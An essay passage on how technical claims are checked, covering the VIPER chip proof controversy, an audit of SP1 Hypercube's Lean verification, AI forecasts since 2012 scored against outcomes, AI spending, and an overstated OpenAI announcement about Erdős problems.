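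Cohn, whose work RSRE was paying for, had made much the same criticism earlier. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* quotes Charter's claim and another company's claim that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification. As far as Cohn knew, nobody had done a formal proof at or near the gate level. Cohn warned that customers who took such claims as assurances against design failure in safety-critical systems could suffer "catastrophic results", and asked anyone who called a chip verified to state the models' level of detail and the assumptions behind them.

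Cohn also thought that verification was making only a minor contribution to the reliability of real systems. The first VIPER chips were already in production when Cohn started the first proof, and companies were advertising them before the second began. The manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents than Cohn. This explains why the errors Cohn found never reached the chips, but it also means that a finished proof would not have shown much about the chips.

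Kershaw, the project leader, replied in a foreword to the NASA review. He accepted that the proof was incomplete in several areas to do with arithmetic, and said he was confident in the design because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips. He also cited Fetzer's argument about physical machines.

The first part of this reply is candid and reasonable. The appeal to Fetzer is beside the point, because Brock and Hunt were not complaining that silicon wears out. Nobody had proved that the block description matched the top-level specification, although both are mathematical objects and such a proof was possible.

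### Charter Technologies and the Ministry

Charter had spent much of its limited capital on VIPER. RSRE received Cohn's critical report in May 1988, but Charter said that nobody showed it the findings until mid-1989, according to a Computer Weekly article that Windley (1990) forwarded to a mailing list in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. If so, Charter kept selling the chip for about a year after RSRE had reason to know that the advertising was wrong.

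VIPER's first user outside defence was Teknis, an Australian company building a railway signalling system worth A$12 million. It learned about the criticism 18 months into the work, and in the summer of 1990 it threatened legal action against Charter and others for misrepresentation. Marconi, which made the chips, had prototypes but no commercial orders. The Ministry had cancelled a meeting that Marconi had requested about what anyone could guarantee. By then Cullyer had left RSRE for a university chair and had indicated that he agreed with the NASA review's conclusions.

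In January 1991 Charter issued a writ against the Ministry, alleging negligent misrepresentation of what the chip could do and how large its market was. An article in The Independent, reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), reported that the Ministry denied the allegations and required Charter to put up £75,000 to cover the Ministry's legal costs if Charter lost. It also reported that Charter stopped trading on 2 May and dropped the action, and that its managing director, Digby Dyke, blamed the losses on VIPER and the Ministry's refusal to renew contracts unrelated to the chip. MacKenzie (2006), in *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, cites an e-mail of 5 June with the subject "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn".

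No court therefore ruled on what a seller means by a mathematical proof. It is also unclear how much the disputed proof contributed to Charter's failure. MacKenzie writes that sales had been far lower than expected and that Britain was in a recession, so Charter might have failed even if Cohn had finished the proof.

While Charter was collapsing, the Ministry defended the chip. Hansard (1991) records a minister saying on 23 May that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved, but that nobody had found an error in the design and it was still the best processor available for safety-critical work. He also said that no safety-critical system under the Ministry's control used it. Three years earlier, his predecessor had expected systems using VIPER to start arriving around 1991. The Ministry had issued the first version of 00-55, its standard requiring proof, only in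 April, too late for Charter.

The specialists in the VIPER controversy probably did not disagree very much about the meaning of "proof", although MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw a fundamental disagreement about it, and the Ministry's spokesman told Computer Weekly that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation". Cohn reports that VIPER's designers understood verification to mean a complete formal proof in a well-understood logic. By that definition they had not verified the chip, and Cohn, Brock, Hunt and eventually Cullyer all accepted this. The companies and the Ministry used the word more loosely with customers who had no way to tell the difference.

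### SP1 Hypercube

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, lets people check a long calculation run by someone they don't trust, without repeating it. It runs the program and produces a short certificate that anyone can verify quickly. Specialists also call this certificate a proof, so it is easy to confuse with a proof about the system's design. The Ethereum Foundation has a team working on zkVMs for Ethereum, a blockchain, where a false certificate could let somebody steal money.

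SP1 Hypercube is Succinct's zkVM. It runs programs written for RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions, and records each instruction it carries out as a row of numbers in a table. The table for addition has 34 columns, which hold values such as the numbers to be added, the result and the address of the next instruction. Equations link the columns, and the certificate shows that every row satisfies them.

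The equations therefore do the job that the gates did in VIPER, and they can be wrong in two ways. If they are too loose, the system is unsound, meaning a cheat can fill in a wrong sum and still get a valid certificate. If they are too strict, the system is incomplete, meaning an honest run of a legitimate program gets no certificate.

On 9 October 2025 Succinct announced that it and Nethermind's formal verification team had verified "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1 Hypercube in the proof assistant Lean. The announcement listed 62 instructions. Nethermind had a contract to handle the 41 arithmetic and logical ones, and Succinct took on the other 21.

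What the two teams set out to prove was soundness, one instruction at a time. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, an audit for the Ethereum Foundation, walks through the theorem for addition. It has three conditions:

1. The row satisfies all the equations.
2. The row records a real instruction. (SP1 fills up its tables with blank rows.)
3. The row's starting values match the state of a reference machine, which follows the official RISC-V specification.

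If all three hold, SP1 and the reference machine end in the same state, with the same sum in the same register and the same address for the next instruction. So if the two registers hold 7 and 5, a row that gives the sum as 13 cannot satisfy the equations.

The theorem concerns a single row. A program that runs for a million steps also depends on the mechanism that connects rows and tables, and on each memory read returning the value last written to that address. The announcement listed both as unverified assumptions, along with some lookup tables and the correctness of Lean.

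The code contained four more assumptions as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A single false axiom allows Lean to prove anything. Gunton found these four reasonable. Two of them concern memory permission checks that should always succeed on SP1. The programmers assumed this because Lean ran out of capacity while working through a loop. Another assumes that SP1's optional memory protection is off. With it on, the equations no longer force every instruction to come from the program the user loaded, so the theorems do not cover SP1 in that mode.

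### What the audit counted

Gunton found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions.

| Type of instruction | Announced | Complete and correct | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One empty theorem |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | Two with no theorem, one with a condition that excludes valid inputs |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six unfinished proofs, four of them also with the wrong specification, and one with no theorem |

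Nethermind, the outside contractor, had therefore finished proofs for 40 of its 41 instructions, and Succinct, which sells the product, had finished 11 of its 21.

A text search before the announcement could have found most of the gaps. The file for two instructions, LUI and AUIPC, contained no theorem. The six unfinished proofs contained the word "sorry", which Lean programmers write in place of a missing step so that the rest of the file will still run. The empty theorem and the wrong specifications were harder to spot. Alex Hicks found them by having an AI agent list every theorem in the code with its assumptions and judge whether each was reasonable given the RISC-V specification.

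### An empty theorem

The SLTI instruction compares a number in a register with a constant, and produces 1 if the register's number is smaller and 0 otherwise. It shares a table with several similar instructions, and the columns of each row show which instruction that row records.

The theorem about SLTI had a condition that column 31 contains 1. Somebody had also copied in a line from the section on a related instruction, SLTU, which required column 31 to contain 0. No row meets both conditions. An if-then statement whose conditions can't all hold is true whatever follows the "then", so a proof assistant will accept a proof of "If x is 0 and x is 1, then 2 + 2 = 5". Lean accepted the SLTI theorem for the same reason, without any "sorry" and without a real argument about SLTI.

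SP1 handled SLTI correctly, and the theorem was easy to prove once the typing mistake was fixed. But if a programmer had broken SLTI before that fix, the proof of the empty theorem would still have passed. A simple safeguard is to ask for one example row that meets all the theorem's conditions, which nobody could have produced for the original SLTI theorem.

### A wrong specification

Computers store large numbers as several bytes, each holding a value from 0 to 255. RISC-V has separate instructions for loading one byte, two bytes (a half-word) and four bytes (a word). If two neighbouring bytes hold 52 and 18, loading the first byte gives 52, and loading both as a half-word gives 52 + 18 × 256, which is 4,660.

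The specifications for the half-word and word instructions both made the reference machine load one byte, because the programmer had left the width at 1 when it should have been 2 for half-words and 4 for words. The theorems therefore stated that SP1's half-word and word instructions behave like byte instructions. In this example, they stated that the half-word instruction should return 52.

The proofs of these theorems were among the unfinished ones. If SP1 loads half-words properly, the theorem as written is false, so anyone trying to finish the proof would probably have got stuck and looked for the reason. Four of the 62 listed instructions had neither a finished proof nor a correct statement to prove.

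### The fault that testing found

Ordinary testing produced the most serious finding. The RISC-V standards group publishes tests that compare a processor with the reference. SP1 version 6.0.2 passed 62 of the 64 tests that applied to it. One failure was on an instruction that SP1 has never supported, and the other was on JALR, which jumps to an address the program has calculated.

To carry out JALR, a processor adds a constant to the number in a register and then sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, which rounds an odd address down by one. SP1 skipped the rounding. If the register holds 1,000 and the constant is 1, the correct destination is 1,000, but SP1 used 1,001. That address failed SP1's check for a multiple of 4, and SP1 crashed.

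The theorem about JALR had a finished proof, but it required the sum before rounding to be a multiple of 4. The sum 1,001 is not, so the theorem excluded exactly the inputs on which SP1 failed. According to a comment in the code, programmers could prove this condition from the equations in a newer version of SP1.

Removing the condition would not have exposed the fault, because the project set out to prove only soundness and the fault was one of completeness. SP1 failed to produce a certificate for certain correct jumps, but it never produced one for a wrong jump. An attacker might have used this to stop the system from working, but not to forge a result. Compilers almost never generate the jumps that trigger the fault, so the practical effect may have been small.

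Succinct acknowledged the fault promptly and fixed it in version 6.1.0. The auditors did not update the Lean proofs to match, but they prepared a correction to the SLTI theorem.

### What improved and what recurred

Outsiders could check SP1's proofs far more easily than VIPER's. VIPER's manufacturers kept the gate-level designs secret, and Brock and Hunt relied partly on interviews and private communications to establish what RSRE had proved. Succinct and Nethermind published their Lean code on the day of the announcement, so the auditors could count the theorems, read their conditions, and identify the 51 instructions the proofs covered. Succinct and Nethermind also listed their main assumptions in the announcement, as the seL4 team had done in 2009, while Charter's advertising mentioned none.

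SP1 also had a better specification. VIPER's designers wrote their own, which left out negative numbers. SP1's proofs used the official RISC-V model, which a separate standards group maintains, so the teams could not adjust it to suit the product. The teams still had to connect each theorem to the right part of the model, and the mistake about half-words arose in that step.

Proof tools had become much better at handling arithmetic by the time of SP1 Hypercube. Cohn never finished proving that VIPER's block design matched its specification, partly because nobody had written a library of theorems about binary digits for HOL. Cohn considered the results for addition, subtraction and comparison neither obviously right nor obviously wrong. For SP1 Hypercube, Nethermind proved 40 of 41 arithmetic and logical instructions correct, including multiplication and division, and the remaining one needed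 only a small correction.

Both teams proved some parts of a processor and announced that they had verified the whole. The proofs that would have joined the parts were missing, between levels for VIPER and between separate rows and tables for SP1. Cohn reported that the manufacturers and the verifier seemed to have worked from different versions of VIPER. Gunton found no record of which version of SP1 the Lean code described.

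Both sets of proofs also assumed that unusual events, such as a reset or an odd jump address, would not happen, although designers are most likely to make mistakes in those cases. Neither audit found a fault that had done any harm. VIPER had no known design errors, and the one fault found in SP1 made it crash.

Gunton praised the announcement for stating its assumptions but wrote that it contained "significant misleading statements", which came partly from simplification for a general audience and partly from errors in the proofs. "Soundness" would have been more accurate than "correctness", and a reader who knew the difference would not have expected the proofs to rule out a crash.

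The audit's other recommendations are mostly about how to organise a proof so that people can check what it covers:

- Combine the many small theorems into a few large ones about the whole system.
- Record which versions of the product and the official specification the proofs describe, and rerun the proofs whenever the relevant code changes.
- Keep the Lean code readable, even if an AI system wrote it.
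- Before announcing a result, test the claims and have both a fresh reviewer and an AI system go through the code.

The first would have prevented most of the trouble with the count. If the teams had written one theorem covering all 62 instructions, Lean would not have accepted it while LUI, AUIPC and the others had no proof, unless somebody wrote "sorry" in place of the missing proofs. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, including any "sorry", so a reader would have needed to check one theorem instead of 62. The single theorem would not have caught the wrong width for half-words or the fault in JALR, which took a careful reading of the specification and a standard set of tests to find.

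## Predictions about AI since 2012, checked against what happened

AI regained its funding and standing while researchers in formal methods were finishing proofs about small programs. The turning point was a 2012 image recognition contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Contestants had to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto missed 15.3 percent of them, and the runner-up missed 26.2 percent. Google bought the three researchers' company the next year, and people who had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for two decades began using it again.

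When funding for AI returned, so did large promises. Many of the new ones came with a date, so they can be checked. Some dates were too early and others too late.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than people within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

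By 2026, the later of Hinton's two deadlines, the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10 percent over the decade. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Estimates of average pay in 2025 range from $520,000 to $571,000. American hospitals offered 1,241 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2026 and filled 97.6 percent of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). The government's statisticians expect radiology employment to grow 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

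Hinton had made a forecast about reading images and given advice about training doctors. The economist Joshua Gans writes in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that he found the forecast compelling at the time but not the advice, because he and his colleagues had looked into what radiologists do all day.

The forecast did fairly well on tests but less well in hospitals. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. Slashdot's summary of the article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025), reports that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when a different hospital uses them. By 2025, regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models, and 48 percent of radiologists used any AI.

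Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists turned out to be bad. Radiology residency lasts five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 finished in about 2022, during a shortage of radiologists.

Radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If a new tool halved that time, 100 hours of a department's work would fall to 82. If doctors then ordered a quarter more scans and the rest of the work grew at the same rate, the total would rise to 102.5 hours, and the department would need slightly more staff than before. Radiology case loads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster. Medicare and Medicaid, the big American public insurers, also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, which would have kept radiologists employed even if the software had been perfect.

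In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* adds that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. This forecast is much more sensible, but it can't be proved wrong because he gave no date.

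Critics of Hinton sometimes overreach too. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts his remark with a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read the results, so the shortage is little evidence for or against it.

### Driverless taxis

In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He expected a software update to turn customers' existing cars into driverless taxis.

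Seven years later, on 3 September 2026, Tesla announced that its taxis had driven a million miles without a safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this included supervised driving. The Cybercab, Tesla's taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, was running only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December.

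Driverless taxis did arrive, mostly from a different company. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven more than 200 million autonomous miles. Its service reached 14 cities when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo does not publish its fleet sizes, but Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and over 3,600 in total (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). That is about 0.4 percent of the million Musk predicted, six years after his deadline.

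California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If Bloomberg's estimates for San Francisco and Los Angeles are about right, each car gives about 24 rides a day. But the cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which affects whether the business can pay for itself.

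The technology arrived nearly forty years after DARPA promised it to Congress. Musk and Hinton each picked something that AI was getting better at, but wrongly assumed that the rest of the job would quickly follow.

### Mathematics

In August 2021 the best AI system got 6.9 percent on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the test, commissioned forecasts for it and three other tests. The forecasters, who competed for prize money, expected the best score on MATH to reach 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022 and 52 percent by 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure startlingly high.

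The table gives the forecasts for 30 June 2022 and the actual results.

| Test | Forecast (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition problems | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4 | 66.6 |

Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, nearly reached the MATH score forecast for 2025 three years early. Google announced it on the day the forecasts closed, and the forecasters would have looked much better if it had come out a day later. But the results on both MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90 percent chance. Even a careful group of professional forecasters, whom Steinhardt had paid separately, had put only about a one in four chance on a MATH score of 50 percent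 by 2026.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the next year. The best score on MATH in June 2023 was 69.6 percent. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score, so the result was close to his median forecast. He concluded that AI experts forecast well when they have to write down numbers, and much worse in casual conversation.

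A larger exercise in 2022 partly supports him. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting general events. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top competition for school students. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to the announcement Simon Willison posted on his blog. A Google model also solved five of the six problems.

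Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 | 43.5 |

One surprise doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, because events with a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happen, but four surprises are stronger evidence. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. The outcomes were not independent, since a general speed-up in AI would raise every score at once, so these figures overstate the forecasters' error. Both groups still clearly underestimated AI, the superforecasters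 by more.

The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

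Forecasters sometimes expect too much of AI on tests and too little on the job. In one survey, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81. They also predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of the survey's forecasts were close, though people underestimated the score on one cybersecurity test by 20 points.

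Since then, the errors have mostly been underestimates. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores predictions that its author made in mid-January. By early March, her prediction for the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person, already looked too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI proved dozens of research theorems that summer, she decided that this prediction had failed too, but when she checked, the case was less clear than she had assumed.

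Few people who make predictions about AI for a living check them against what happened. The annual State of AI Report does, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025.

### AI 2027

The most closely graded set of predictions is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, leads the project. In the scenario, AI automates programming early in 2027, then automates AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

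In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, one of the scenario's writers answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move so fast. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but his median estimate had moved to 2028 while they were writing. Others on the team had later estimates.

The scenario contained many figures, so the team could grade it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. It had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which is a third of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion when the scenario had predicted $18 billion.

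AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario had predicted. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 and the best system scored 74.5 percent. The team also admitted that a graph it had shared of future coding ability contained an error. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that companies would use them anyway.

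A second grading, later in 2026, raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, because the AI Futures Project had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including its poor predictions of mid-2025 test scores. The team also noted that, contrary to the story, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort and the leading American companies were not yet secure against organised criminals and disgruntled employees.

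A drawback of measuring pace is that an event that fails to happen on time lowers the pace only a little, and the scenario can still be defended as a slower version of itself. Simon could have defended his 1960 forecast in the same way. The AI Futures Project guards against this by publishing new dates and keeping the old ones public.

The main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The team's forecasts got later during 2025, but in April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than either expected.

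The dates depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a group that tests AI systems, notes that changing one setting in the project's model could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The project later added other methods, partly because people disagreed so much about this setting. Its favourite starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast. The method assumes that the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

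1. Kokotajlo puts today's uplift at 2, so the part above 1 is 1.
2. He thinks that part doubles every five months.
3. He expects an automated coder at an uplift of 20, where the part above 1 is 19.
4. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The first step is the weak point. METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, though it thinks this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4. The same calculation gives about 44 months starting from 1.04 and about 13 months starting from 4. The project's three methods give similar dates, which reassured Kokotajlo, but the same few people chose the inputs to all three.

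### Forecasts still to score

Two of the boldest current forecasts come from founders of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028, a figure Digg reported as provisional (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). By minimal AGI he means roughly a system that can do the mental tasks one would expect of an ordinary person. Demis Hassabis used a stricter definition, a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal (*'It's Soon'*, October 2026). He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

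| Forecaster | Forecast | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" | End of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | Even odds of an automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | Autumn 2028 to autumn 2029 |
| Lifland (April 2026) | Even odds of an automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| The 2022 tournament | AGI, at 1 percent (superforecasters) or 9 percent (experts) | 2030 |
| METR | AI does 99 percent of AI research | About 2032 |

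Some of these predictions will be easier to score than others. The answer to the tournament's question depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists, which is an odd rule but does give an answer. Legg's prediction could lead to an argument about what an ordinary person can do. The AI Futures Project now says that its forecasts apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a new law or a market crash slows the work, that condition fails and nobody can judge the forecasts by their dates.

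*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. A mid-2026 review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, grades three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fade away.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the dates matter as much as the forecasters suppose. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they agree that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations change slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

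Radiologists and driverless taxis are good evidence for Kapoor and colleagues' view that AI spreads slowly, and the Olympiad, where judges can mark every answer, fits it too. The rise in coding agents is evidence against it, or at least shows that some organisations change very fast. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Nearly everything so far has taken longer to spread than its promoters said, but the prediction is hard to check because Kapoor and colleagues give no date until which change must stay slow.

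Hassabis and Legg work for a company that is spending enormous sums on the assumption that people like them are right. This doesn't make them wrong, but Feigenbaum had a similar stake in expert systems in the 1980s.

### Where the money comes from now

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, took the figure from Bloomberg's count, which covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. For 2026 alone, figures in Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, come to as much as $740 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The same four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google,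 Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*

In 1985, the best year for expert systems, private investors put about $1 billion into them, or roughly $3 billion in today's money. The four companies plan to spend about 250 times that inflation-adjusted amount in 2026. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative added about $1 billion over ten years, and the four companies plan to spend twice that every day. These comparisons slightly overstate current spending on AI, because some of the companies' money pays for ordinary cloud computing.

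Customers are also paying for AI, which they hardly did in the 1960s and did only a little in the 1980s. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). That is a rate of $68 billion a year, already more than *AI 2027* projected for its leading company by the end of 2026. Most of the scenario's readers in 2025 thought its numbers were too high.

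The same filing shows why investors were nervous. Revenue grew 47 percent over the previous quarter, down from 144 percent the quarter before. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year, less than the five- to sevenfold growth the AI Futures Project had assumed even after allowing for a slowdown. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the current rate, so Anthropic cannot pay unless revenue keeps growing quickly.

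Shares fell hard in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, put this down to worries about financing, about the returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Chip companies did worse. An index of their shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua (December 2026), in *U.S. stocks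 sink as AI sell-off deepens...*

The change of funder has protected AI research from some risks and exposed it to others. In the 1970s a few officials at ARPA, or one act of Congress, could end a laboratory's funding. No official could do that to Alphabet, which can draw on its own profitable business. But most of the money still comes from a handful of organisations whose fortunes are linked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing to Anthropic, so part of what they expect to earn from their data centres depends on Anthropic paying its bills. The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. They have to find the rest elsewhere, for example by borrowing, which DARPA never had to do.

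### Who expects another winter

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who complained in the 1990s that AI had retreated into narrow problems, keeps a yearly scorecard of his own predictions. In the January 2024 scorecard, he warned that another AI winter might be just around the corner. Nearly three years later, it has not arrived, and AI companies' revenues have grown many times over.

The investors who sold in November had a narrower fear, that the companies had paid too much too soon. A month-old, 12 percent fall in an index is far from a lasting loss of funding. The companies still planned to spend almost twice as much in 2026 as they had in 2025.

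Hassabis, Legg and the AI Futures Project expect rapid progress and no winter. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect the systems' capabilities to improve rapidly, so both sides of the main argument about AI agree that the technology is unlikely to stall. A winter could still come, because a technology that works can disappoint its funders. For example, DARPA's speech researchers met their targets in 1976 but still lost their funding.

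Payments on the leases and loans are due on fixed dates. If hospitals, law firms and governments take as long to reorganise as Kapoor and colleagues expect, those payments could come due years before the benefits arrive, and funding could run out while the models were still improving. If Legg is right about 2027, funding probably won't run out.

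## How AI developers report results, and who checks them

Investors and customers mostly learn what an AI system can do from the company that sells it. Outsiders can't check a forecast until its date arrives, but they can check a claim about what a system has already done as soon as the company makes it. In October 2025, a claim by an OpenAI executive failed such a check almost immediately.

### Two announcements about Erdős problems

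The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hard problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues online. The mathematician Mark Sellke reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

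Bloom explained that a problem is open in his catalogue if he doesn't personally know of a paper that solves it (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found papers with solutions he didn't know about. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

GPT-5 had still been useful, because it found papers that a specialist had missed. The only false part of the claim was the word "unsolved", which made a literature search sound like ten discoveries. The error arose in a single retelling, when an executive loosely repeated a mathematician's careful wording.

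On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Erdős's about distances between points. Erdős wanted to know the largest number of pairs among n points that can lie exactly one unit apart. In a ten-by-ten grid with neighbours one unit apart, there are 180 such pairs, nine in each of the ten rows and ten columns. Mathematicians had long believed that grids with carefully chosen spacing were essentially the best arrangement, and that the largest number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n.

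The blog Computational Complexity gives the exact theorem. For some fixed number ε greater than zero, there are ever larger sets of n points in which the number of pairs is at least n to the power 1 + ε. If ε were 0.01, a set of 10¹⁰⁰ points would have at least ten pairs for every point, and a set of 10²⁰⁰ points at least a hundred. The improvement is tiny for any number of points a person could draw, but Erdős had conjectured that no such ε exists.

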